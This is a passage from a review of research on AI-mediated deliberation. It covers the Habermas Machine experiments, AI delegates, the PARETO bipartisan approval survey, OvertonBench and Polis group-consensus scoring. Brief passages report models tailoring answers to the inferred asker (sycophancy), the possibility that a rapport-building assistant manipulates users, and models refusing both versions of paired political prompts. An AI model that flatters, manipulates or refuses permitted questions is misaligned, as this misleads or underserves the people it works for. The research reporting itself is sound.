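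Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not change. This suggests that exposure to other views was not enough to increase agreement, but it doesn't show that an AI was necessary. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when human mediators wrote the preferred statement. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the change may come from private mediation rather than anything distinctive about AI.

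The final experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly sessions and considered nine questions, without the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally hears. Group agreement rose again. Because every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could see whether opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support rose from 60 to 75 percent for reducing the prison population, from 39 to 51 percent for making asylum easier, and from 42 to 57 percent for encouraging national pride, while opinions on Brexit did not change.

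Such shifts could come from political bias in the statements. The researchers tested this and found no significant relationship between the statements' slant and changes in opinion, but the estimate was positive and too uncertain to rule out a modest effect. The possibility matters because *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that several families of language models consistently slant the texts they draft or improve on contested topics.

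### How minorities fared

About 77 percent of the rounds in the main cohorts began with members on different sides. To measure each side's influence on the text, the researchers used a model that turns texts into lists of numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line between "disagree" and "agree". They then estimated which mixture of the two sides' opinions matched each statement's position. Minority members made up 29 percent of these groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

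We can compare these weights with the best weights under different objectives. Suppose the majority's position is 0 and the minority's is 1, so a statement with a minority weight of 0.29 sits at 0.29. If people's dissatisfaction grows in proportion to their distance from the statement, the best position under the mean objective is 0, because any move towards the minority displeases more people than it pleases. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, the best position under the mean objective is 0.29, the minority's share. Under maximin, the best position is 0.5 in both cases, however small the minority is. The statements therefore gave minorities more weight than a united majority needed to concede, but less than maximin would have.

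The voting rule was the same before and after the critiques, so it can't explain the increase to 0.36. Tessler and colleagues think that the first statements appealed to the majority and drew objections from the minority, and that the revisions then took those objections into account. The measure captures only which side a text leans towards, and an average can hide groups in which the minority had little influence.

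Although the text moved towards the minority, people's opinions moved more often towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority in 20 to 26 percent, even though the majority had more members who could have changed their minds. If every change came from one person switching sides, a minority member was roughly three times as likely to switch as a majority member.

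This could mean that the majority had better arguments or that dissenters gave way. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not shift further towards the majority, which suggests that repetition was not the cause. But the experiments don't show whether people were persuaded or wanted to fit in. This matters for judging the system, because a method that protects minorities should not produce agreement by wearing them down.

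Melanie Garson, an expert in conflict resolution at University College London, told the Taipei Times (2024) that some minorities might be too small to influence group statements even though the outcome affects them disproportionately. If a minority makes up 2 percent of a population, about nine in ten randomly formed groups of five will include none of its members, so no one from the minority can write a critique to correct those groups' drafts.

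### What an endorsement means

Participants rated how much they personally agreed with each statement, so the most direct reading of a high rating is that they shared its view. There is some evidence for this reading, since the more people endorsed the final statement, the more their later positions reflected what the rest of their group had thought at the start.

Many participants seem to have endorsed a statement without changing their minds. In surveys after each round, they reported no change of view 60 percent of the time and a move towards the group 30 percent of the time. Yet in 67 percent of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. The statement may have expressed what many of them already thought, with better wording or useful qualifications.

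A person can also endorse a statement as a fair account of the discussion. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a 2026 follow-up by Tessler and colleagues, defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. A statement that records where a group agrees and where it still disagrees can count as common ground. This partly answers the objection that aiming for consensus hides conflict, but it also means that a high rating doesn't necessarily show support for any policy.

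A third possibility is that participants deferred to the algorithm. They knew it had written the statements, and some may have assumed it was impartial. In the surveys they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, though people don't always notice such pressure. A stronger test would give endorsement consequences, for example by asking people to sign the statement publicly or to vote on a policy based on it, and would ask for their opinions again some weeks later.

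### The untested voting rules

The Habermas Machine used the Schulze method, which can let a slim majority override everyone else. In the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues prefer rankings to scores because rankings don't require comparisons between people and are less open to exaggeration. They also note that a designer could replace the voting rule with one that gives minorities more influence.

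None of the 2024 experiments compared the Schulze method with such a rule. The researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and found that the simulated election contributed most to participants' approval. That supports using some election, but not the Schulze method in particular. The earlier experiment by Bakker and colleagues found no reliable benefit from choosing drafts by their lowest predicted score instead of their average, though that experiment had several weaknesses.

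The number of statements affects how much the voting rule could matter. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes data from the citizens' assembly, where each group ranked four initial statements and then four revised ones. With five voters and four statements, the proportional veto core lets two people block a statement they both rank last. Under the Schulze method, that statement still wins if the other three rank it first. A lone dissenter could use the veto core to block their three least favourite of the system's 16 drafts, but can't block any of four statements. Changing the rule might therefore help a lone dissenter most in the simulated election among those drafts, where the effect would depend on the reward model's predictions.

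The participants' rankings are public, so researchers could begin to fill this gap without a new experiment by counting how often the Schulze method, the Borda score and a veto rule select different statements. If the rules nearly always select the same statement, the choice between them matters little for groups this small. If they often select different ones, researchers could run a new trial in which participants rate each rule's winner, then compare the ratings, especially those of the least satisfied participants.

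In Blair and Larson's test on simulated people, statements from the original Habermas Machine (average perplexity 15.69) suited the least satisfied person far worse than statements from their search method. However, an older model wrote the Habermas Machine statements, and its style may have been unfamiliar to the newer model that scored them.

### From five people to thousands

The 2026 follow-up examines whether AI mediation could help democratic processes combine mass participation, careful deliberation and political equality, which the political scientist James Fishkin argued they struggle to do. A referendum gives many people an equal say but involves little deliberation. In a citizens' assembly, participants deliberate carefully and as equals, but there are few of them.

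The Habermas Machine needs more than a fair voting rule to treat participants equally. If its reward model predicts some people's preferences less accurately, the vote represents those people less accurately. The follow-up warns that this could happen to people who write in non-standard English or explain themselves less clearly. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. They also acknowledge that the 2024 system had no way to ensure that its drafts represented the range of opinions in a group.

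The system's main weakness for deliberation is that it doesn't check facts, so misinformed opinions can lead to a misinformed statement. The follow-up proposes adding expert evidence, or an AI assistant that helps people learn about the issue before they write. An assistant that builds rapport with people could also manipulate them, so the follow-up calls for close monitoring.

Tessler and colleagues propose working in stages to increase participation. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, each agreeing on a statement. The system would then look for common ground within each of ten clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. People could inspect the statements at each stage, which is easier than checking one text against a thousand opinions.

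Staging also creates a risk for minorities that the follow-up does not examine. If each table passed on only its majority's position, a view held by 30 percent of residents would have a majority at only about 5 of 100 randomly formed tables and would almost certainly disappear at the next stage. Conversely, 216 of the thousand residents could decide the outcome if they made up six of the ten people at six of the ten tables in each of six of the ten clusters. Statements that gave minorities proportional weight at every stage would avoid both results, but the experiments tested this only within single groups.

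*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well language models summarise 1,000 opinions at once, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives. With every model, people who thought they held a minority opinion found the summary less representative than others did. Any short summary that covers common views first is likely to produce some gap, so the result doesn't prove that the models are unfair to minorities, but it does show that good results in groups of five may not carry over to much larger groups.

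### AI delegates

AI agents could deliberate for people who lack the time. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an agent that interviews them, keeps notes on their views and then joins discussions in their absence. Agents write opinions, propose group statements and rank the proposals, and the Schulze method determines the winner. By late May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations.

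The agents' opinions were more alike when they relied on their notes (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means the same) than when they first interviewed the user about the topic (0.649, from only 33 opinions). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began with the same four words. Such agents may agree because they run on similar models, in which case a statement broadly acceptable to them would reveal little about their users. Users can correct what an agent writes, but only 8 of the 91 who submitted opinions through an agent on the site ever did.

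Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a statement across ten deliberations. Two AI judges compared the statements with a baseline that a model wrote from a single prompt. The Schulze winner represented the agents' users better than the baseline in 62 percent of comparisons according to one judge and 93 percent according to the other. A different method of combining the same rankings scored 57 and 88 percent, so switching between these methods made less difference than switching judges. A model told to be specific wrote the statements that policymakers could most easily act on, but the judges disagreed about how representative they were, scoring them 26 and 87 percent. Until people rate the statements, such comparisons can't show which method users would find most acceptable.

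*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) found that AI delegates can agree too easily. In 1,000 simulated deliberations about rules for groups of AI agents, the delegates always agreed at the earliest opportunity. The researchers therefore had them divide a budget among four priorities, a task with unavoidable losers. The contrast between the two tasks suggests that participants can agree on a text because it commits them to nothing. The Habermas Machine's statements didn't require participants to give anything up either.

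In 5,947 further simulations, a delegate moved the budget closer to its user's preferences if the user told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. Delegates that spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also had more influence. Equal numbers of delegates therefore don't guarantee equal influence. A rule that limits message length would remove one of these advantages, but it is harder to regulate how much a delegate cooperates.

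The researchers then had 746 people in the US try three processes. On a ten-point scale, average satisfaction was 7.6 when people joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when a delegate represented them and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget. People rated direct discussion and delegation about equally fair. Anthis and colleagues report that delegates closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure comes from one questionnaire, and their results on two other satisfaction measures imply about 58 and 40 percent. In all three processes the other participants were AI personas, so the trial does not show how people would feel about losing an argument to another person's delegate.

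### Guided reflection before a discussion

An AI system can also prepare people to deliberate with each other instead of writing a group statement for them. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 people in the US to one of three kinds of preparation for discussing a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Participants then discussed the policy by text in 391 groups of three.

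A language model scored each message for qualities such as justification, respect for counterarguments and effort to build consensus. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups and 0.27 higher than groups that had reflected in writing. About 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored above the typical control group. Only groups with members on opposing sides benefited, scoring 0.38 standard deviations above the control groups. Because the same model served as chatbot and judge, the scores could favour a style of argument that the chatbot encouraged, although the researchers checked them against another model and a sample of human judgements.

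Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for opponents and a better understanding of their reasons than people who had reflected in writing. Most differences between the three conditions faded after the discussion. By then, opinions had changed by about the same total amount in all three.

After an ordinary text discussion, the gap between the most extreme members of the control groups narrowed by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 points in the groups that used the chatbot. In the 2024 Habermas Machine experiments, people who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge, but they could not reply to one another. The experiments therefore show that AI mediation reduced division more than reading did, but not that it works better than a conversation.

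### Evidence from other countries

All of the Habermas Machine's participants lived in the UK. Tessler and colleagues see no reason to think the results are specific to the UK, but the closest evidence from elsewhere comes from studies with different designs. Konya and colleagues used AI to help Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders write joint statements, first in separate dialogues and then together. The participants were already committed to peacebuilding and the project had no comparison group, so it shows that such statements are possible in a severe conflict, but not how much the AI contributed.

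In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (2025), one-to-one discussions with an AI increased empathy across cultures among American participants but not among Latin Americans. A system that works equally well for both sides in one country could therefore work better for one side in another.

Attitudes to AI may also affect who takes part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found them less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that the survey did not test people's reactions to actual AI outputs, which might change some minds. But if people who distrust AI stay away, even a statement that every participant endorses will leave out their objections.

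## Surveys of how opposing sides rate the same AI answer

In the deliberation experiments, people judged statements written on behalf of a group, but most chatbot answers go to one person reading alone. Researchers can test whether people on both sides of an issue would accept the same answer by showing it to both and comparing their ratings. Stray and colleagues did this in 2026 with 7,434 people in the US and released the results as a dataset called PARETO.

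### How the survey worked

The researchers chose 20 disputes over values, including abortion, gun control and deportation. For each issue, they used one standard survey question, such as whether abortion should be legal, to divide people into two sides. They also took ten questions per issue from Reddit and edited them only lightly. Two of the ten were neutral, and the rest leaned mildly or strongly towards one side, as in "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

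AI models wrote 1,600 answers of about 150 words each, eight for each of the 200 questions. Five of the eight were the default answers of Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama Maverick, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three. Two argued for opposite sides, and the third, a balanced answer, gave each side a paragraph of equal length and ended with the trade-offs.

Participants stated their position on four issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements. The main results are based on agreement with "I approve of this AI response", scored from 0 to 1.

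Each answer had only about 19 raters, too few to compare the two sides reliably, so Stray and colleagues averaged the scores for each kind of answer, such as Claude's default answers, over the ten questions on an issue. This gave roughly 90 raters per side if the sides were equal in size. Their results for an issue therefore describe kinds of answer rather than individual answers.

### Maximum equal approval and maximin

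Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' average approval of an answer y. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other possible answer would raise one side's score without lowering the other's. The maximum equal approval answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|. The restriction to the frontier is needed because an answer that both sides hated equally would also have a gap of zero.

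If both sides give an answer on the frontier the same score, m, it is the maximin answer. Any other answer on the frontier that gets more than m from one side must get less than m from the other, so its lowest score is below m. Stray and colleagues expect such an equal-score answer to exist on most issues, because small changes in wording should shift approval only slightly, so the frontier should have no large gaps. If the frontier runs from answers that one side rates higher to answers that the other side rates higher, it must cross the line of equal approval.

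When there are only a few answers to choose from, the two rules can select different ones. Suppose one answer on the frontier scores 0.55 and 0.60 with the two sides, and another scores 0.80 and 0.58. The first is the maximum equal approval answer because it has the smaller gap, but maximin selects the second because its lowest score is higher. Choosing the first would lower one side's score by 0.25 to raise the other's by 0.02, which is hard to justify.

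The choice of rule made almost no difference in PARETO. Balanced answers won 12 of the 20 issues under either rule. Claude's default answers won one more issue under maximin, and Gemini's won one fewer.

Both rules give the two sides equal weight whatever their size, but Stray and colleagues note that a developer could instead aim for approval in proportion to each side's numbers.

### Balanced answers against one-sided answers

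The table shows average approval across the 20 issues. The first column of scores is for the side that more conservatives take on each issue.

| Kind of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues where it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
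| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. On school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech, the best kind reached 0.70 with both. These scores amount to mild approval, since 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree".

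On average, each side's approval was 0.06 (about 8 percent) lower for a balanced answer than for one arguing their own side, and 0.27 lower for one arguing the other side. On these averages, a developer who maximises mean approval would choose the balanced answer unless one side made up more than about 78 percent of users. Maximin would also choose the balanced answer.

Balanced answers also left the fewest people strongly dissatisfied. Stray and colleagues averaged each person's ratings on all seven statements and counted scores of 0.25 or less. Balanced answers received such scores 4 percent of the time, default answers 7 percent and one-sided answers 14 percent.

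A one-sided answer might still beat the balanced answer in a majority vote, for example if 55 percent of users are on one side and most of them slightly prefer an answer that argues their case. The survey can't show how often this would happen, because each participant saw only one answer per issue.

Balanced answers reduced approval much more on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent on abortion when they read a balanced answer instead of one arguing their side, and liberals' approval fell by 14 percent on moving police funding to social services. Because these answers gave both sides equal space, Stray and colleagues attribute the drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. A developer who used balanced answers on every issue would therefore lose more approval from some people than the average suggests.

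Participants distinguished approval from fairness. On average, agreement that an answer was fair was no more than 2 percent lower for balanced answers than for one-sided ones. This is encouraging because psychologists have often found a "hostile media effect", in which partisans see even-handed coverage as biased against them. It also suggests that some of the drop in approval came from participants wanting to hear agreement, which is a weaker complaint than unfair treatment.

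### Which way default answers lean

The default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama all pleased the liberal side more, and GPT had the largest gap, at 0.12. Grok's average gap was only 0.01 because its leans on different issues largely cancelled out. Its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Grok reached the Pareto frontier on only one of the 20 issues. On the other 19, some other kind of answer did better with one side without doing worse with the other.

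The other models also varied in which side they favored. On school vouchers and hate speech, most default answers pleased the conservative side more. Most participants were not consistently liberal or consistently conservative across their four issues, so sorting them by party would have put many on the wrong side of particular disputes.

Answers also received lower approval when the question was worded in a politically charged way rather than neutrally, especially for default answers. A test that uses only neutrally worded questions may therefore make a chatbot seem more acceptable than it is in ordinary use.

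The survey tested models from early 2026 with extended reasoning switched off. Developers have since released newer models, but no one appears to have rerun the survey on them and published the results. The questions, answers and ratings are public, so other researchers could repeat it.

### Perceived political slant

In an earlier survey, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models and asked more than 10,000 people in the US which political side the answers favoured. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

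OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, and xAI's models came second. A year later, xAI's Grok had the smallest average lean in PARETO. The model may have changed, but the two surveys also used different measures, so they cannot show a trend.

When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more willing to use the model. This supports the finding that balanced answers don't necessarily drive users away. But both parties may see no slant in an answer and still be dissatisfied with it, for example if a chatbot refuses to discuss the death penalty.

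Harrison also reports Hall's warning that an answer people see as neutral may be factually wrong, and that careful neutrality may favour the status quo. Someone who wants to abolish the death penalty, for example, might object that an answer listing good arguments on both sides gives no reason to change anything.

### How many viewpoints an answer covers

People may divide into more than two sides on a question. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how many groups of people feel that an answer represents their view. Its benchmark, OvertonBench, uses 60 questions and 1,208 participants chosen to match the US population. Each participant wrote an opinion on three questions, voted on other people's opinions and rated how well eight models' answers represented their own.

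The researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups with similar views. An answer covers a group's view if the group rates it at least 4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the answer's score is the share of views it covers. On gun control, the researchers found six views. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws, held by 61 percent, and a mixed position, held by 5 percent, would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each view by its number of supporters, which would give this answer about 0.66.

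The models scored 0.35 to 0.41 on average. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.69. On the weighted version, the average was 0.48, below the 0.52 an answer would get by covering only the largest group's view on every question. So the models often failed to represent even the most common view well enough to reach the threshold.

These results look much worse than PARETO's, partly because the threshold is high. The required rating of 4 out of 5 corresponds to 0.75 on PARETO's scale, which is above the average rating either side gave balanced answers. People may also approve of an answer that only partly represents their view. OvertonBench tested older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

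Covering more views can conflict with seeming neutral. Across the seven models and 15 questions included in both OvertonBench and the slant survey, models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted; the correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41. But with only seven models, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance more than a third of the time. Still, Poole-Dayan and colleagues plausibly suggest that a vague centrist answer may seem neutral because it leaves out minority views.

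Coverage also differs from approval because adding a view never lowers coverage but can lower approval. A sixth view may make an answer tedious or offend the five groups whose views were already included. Ratings from real people would reflect these reactions, which an automatic count of viewpoints would miss.

Developers can train models directly to cover a range of perspectives. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded small models for matching a list of reference perspectives without repeating themselves. On their automatic test, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 46.7, up from 27.2 when they only told it to give several perspectives. A model wrote the reference perspectives and people reviewed them, so the gain does not show that more groups would feel represented.

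Researchers have rarely tested coverage of viewpoints within parts of a population. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found four that tested coverage against a whole population and none that met their criteria for testing it by country or subgroup.

### When several answers have majority support

If several answers are acceptable to most people, a developer can protect a minority without giving up majority support. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for such cases in Malaysia. Their example is the date of the country's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. Either year can be reasonable, and a system that rewards only one will discourage the other.

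Twenty Malaysians judged AI answers to 107 prompts, with three people judging three answers to each prompt. They could accept as many answers as they liked. On 85 prompts (79 percent), more than one answer was acceptable to at least two of the three people. Keeping only the most widely accepted answer to those prompts would have discarded another that a majority accepted.

The 79 percent is less informative than it seems. Participants accepted 65 percent of all answers, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had more than one answer with majority support. When all three people had to agree, several answers passed on 21 percent of prompts, close to the 18 percent or so expected by chance. The figures mainly show that people often accept more than one answer when they can. That is still useful to know, because the usual method of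 asking raters to pick a favourite hides it.

The study doesn't show that opposing groups accept the same answers, because the researchers assigned raters at random and the three people judging a prompt might all have held the same view. A survey of young Malaysians cited by Chua and colleagues found 49 percent in favour of keeping privileges for Bumiputera, the country's Malay and indigenous peoples, and 48 percent in favour of equal treatment. A larger study could run a sharper test by recruiting both camps and measuring how often they accept the same answer about that policy.

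### Neutrality as equal treatment

Developers usually define political neutrality by how a model behaves, not by whether both sides approve. Meta's stated aim was for Llama 4 to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue". Anthropic's even-handedness test, published in 2025, checks whether Claude treats paired requests from opposite political positions with equal care. OpenAI's test uses liberal, neutral and conservative wordings of questions on the same topics to check for faults such as expressing a political opinion as the model's own or covering one side more fully. Stray and colleagues object that such tests consider only the American left–right divide and use no human ratings.

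A model can treat two sides equally without either side approving of its answers. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gives models legally equivalent scenarios about different countries and measures how differently they respond. The model with the smallest disparity, GPT-OSS-120B, refused exactly one version in only 3.8 percent of pairs. It often refused both, which treats the countries equally but gives neither country's supporters an answer.

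Treating both sides equally and getting equal approval from them can require different texts. If one side trusts AI less, it may be less satisfied with a text that treats both sides identically, and equal approval might then require giving its arguments more space. In PARETO, this conflict was small on average, because paragraphs of equal length produced nearly equal approval.

Another approach relies on expert judgement. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), senior experts turned the editorial norms of journalism and political institutions into a flowchart for deciding whether an answer is approximately neutral. *NewsBench* (2026) uses a language model to judge AI answers about the news by such standards. An editorial standard can justify an accurate answer that one side dislikes, which an approval score cannot do. But it also lets a small group decide what counts as neutral,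 and both works acknowledge that other definitions are possible.

The US government defines ideological neutrality by what developers do. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. Hall observed in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias.

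A developer could comply with the order's definition and still produce answers that only one side likes, because training data can introduce an unintended lean. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. PARETO instead treats diversity programmes as a dispute between two sides and counts approval from each side equally. A developer who followed the order might therefore produce a different answer about diversity than one who aimed for equal approval.

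### What a single rating leaves out

PARETO's participants rated answers to other people's questions once, immediately after reading them. Their approval correlated strongly with trust in the AI and willingness to use it again, but they reported all three in the same sitting, so the correlation is weak evidence about behaviour. A loss of 0.06 might matter little to someone reading one answer but still make a regular user switch to a chatbot that always agrees with them. A trial that let people choose between chatbots for several months could test this.

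Real chatbots may also have information about their users' views. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user's belief was revealed. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that models adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking, even on standard political questionnaires. A default answer that pleases both sides in a survey may therefore differ from what either side receives in a long conversation.

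Each side's average rating can hide dissatisfied people on that side. For example, a chatbot could satisfy liberals and conservatives on average while offending many women in both groups. Dividing people by their position on a policy worked well for PARETO's questions, where age, sex and ethnicity made little further difference to approval, but it may work less well elsewhere. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts from a model without safety filtering. Men found the answers less toxic and less stereotyped than women did, and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than White participants did.

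Someone must also decide how many sides to recognise. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing them by size, using a method that guarantees representation to any cohesive group above a certain share of the population. That share is half if the method allows two sides and a tenth if it allows ten, though few readers would want ten positions in a 150-word answer. Critics of formal equality might object that treating a powerful side and a weak one alike preserves the imbalance. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives each member of a smaller side more influence, which helps when the smaller side is also the weaker one. Equal approval would give the same advantage to a small but powerful side.

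The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They set fixed shares of conservatives, moderates and liberals, and had to raise the pay to find enough conservatives. Most participants were women, and the average age was 40. Researchers could repeat the survey in a country with several large parties, where a balanced answer may need more than two paragraphs.

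Approval is also an uncertain guide to accuracy, even when the dispute is mainly about values. Stray and colleagues expect people to reject misleading arguments from their opponents and weak arguments for their own side, so that the best-approved answers will tend to be factual, but they did not test this. Both sides could still approve an answer containing an error that neither noticed or that both believed. Participants also complained about boilerplate and false balance, which affect whether an acceptable answer is useful. A future survey could add factual errors to otherwise balanced answers and measure how far approval falls on each side.

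## Public consultations that score statements by agreement across groups

In the PARETO survey, researchers decided in advance which two sides to compare. A public consultation can instead identify the sides from people's votes. Polis, open-source software dating from 2012, does this and then ranks statements by their support across all the groups. Governments, campaigners and at least one AI developer have used it, so it provides examples of bridging outside the laboratory.

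### From votes to opinion groups

The organiser of a Polis conversation describes a topic and usually supplies some opening statements. Participants then write their own in fewer than 140 characters, according to *Polis* by The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains the software. Other participants see the statements in a semi-random order and respond with agree, disagree or pass, but they can't reply to one another.

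Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software turns the votes into groups:

1. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, entering 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements.
2. Where a participant has not voted on a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote on that statement.
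3. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map by principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which the votes differ most. People who voted alike end up close together.
4. It divides the map into two to five clusters, choosing the number that gives the most similarity within clusters and the least between them.

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) criticises these steps because principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data and the clustering can put people in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

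### Multiplying the groups' agreement

Polis scores each statement by its *group-informed consensus*. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines this as the product, over all groups g, of

(1 + A(g)) / (2 + N(g)),

where N(g) is the number of people in group g who voted on the statement, including those who passed, and A(g) is the number who agreed. Each factor estimates the probability that a random member of the group would agree. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate moderate when there are few votes. If three members of a group voted and all disagreed, the group's factor is 0.2, but if a hundred did so, it is about 0.01. A small united group can therefore sink a statement that everyone else supports, provided that enough of its members have voted on it.

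In the example of the 100 users, if each group's approval score is the share of its members who agree, without smoothing, the formula gives Q a score of 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.168, R 0.125 and P 0.027. It therefore selects Q, while maximin over the same groups selects R. The formula is Nash welfare with groups as the units, so C's low approval lowers Q's score substantially, but approval from A and B can make up for it.

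The formula protects small groups, but it does little for dissenters who are scattered across groups. If there are two equal groups, a statement that 70 percent of each group accepts scores 0.49, and a statement that all of one group and 45 percent of the other accept scores 0.45. The first ranks higher even though slightly fewer people accept it. Chooi and colleagues contrast the formula with the proportional veto core, which protects every coalition of voters, not only the clusters an algorithm has found.

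### How the grouping changes the result

The ranking can change when the software draws the groups differently, even if no one changes a vote:

| Groups | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.027 | 0.168 | 0.125 |
| A, with B and C merged | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| A, B, and C split in two | 0.003 | 0.050 | 0.063 |

In the last row, the software splits C into two clusters because its members disagree about other statements. Both clusters give P, Q and R the same scores that C did before. C's low score for Q now counts twice, so R wins. A fixed threshold also becomes harder to meet as the number of groups grows. A statement that 80 percent of every group accepts scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five.

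Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations, nearly all from the past decade, to see how much such grouping choices matter. Polis reported two groups in 85 of the 114 conversations with a recorded number. It only searches for two or more groups, so it would look for a division even in a public that agreed about nearly everything. The grouping also depends on the order in which votes arrived, because each update starts from the previous grouping. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes without that history, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, rising in 33 of them.

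Gelauff does not claim that the new groupings are better. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* also acknowledges that there is no one "right way" to detect groups. An organiser who wants to claim broad agreement could therefore recalculate the scores under several reasonable groupings and report only the statements that rank highly in all of them.

### Who takes part and what they see

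The product leaves out any group that does not take part. If nobody from C took part, Q would still win, with 0.56, but P would move from last place to second, with 0.27 against R's 0.25. The change in ranking below first place matters because organisers usually take a list of high-scoring statements from a consultation, not a single winner.

Those who do take part see only some of the statements. In conversations that kept accepting new statements, the median participant voted on about 15 percent of those available, according to Gelauff. From 2018, Polis favoured statements that people agreed with when choosing what to show next. After ten votes, a statement with unanimous agreement had 121 times the priority of an equally distinctive one with unanimous disagreement. A software fault switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026. The weighting saves people from voting on proposals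 with little chance of wide support, but it also makes an unpopular statement less likely to reach the minority that might support it.

Organisers also shape the list of statements. Half of them wrote at least 23 statements before voting opened, and across the conversations Gelauff could classify, they rejected about 45 percent of the statements participants submitted. A few very large conversations account for much of that figure. Small and colleagues acknowledge that moderation can introduce bias and that the system relies on well-meaning moderators.

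It is also unclear how far the votes measure opinions people already held. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* notes that participants may see results while still voting, and that observers have asked whether Polis is meant to survey a population or develop a consensus.

### Ride-hailing in Taiwan

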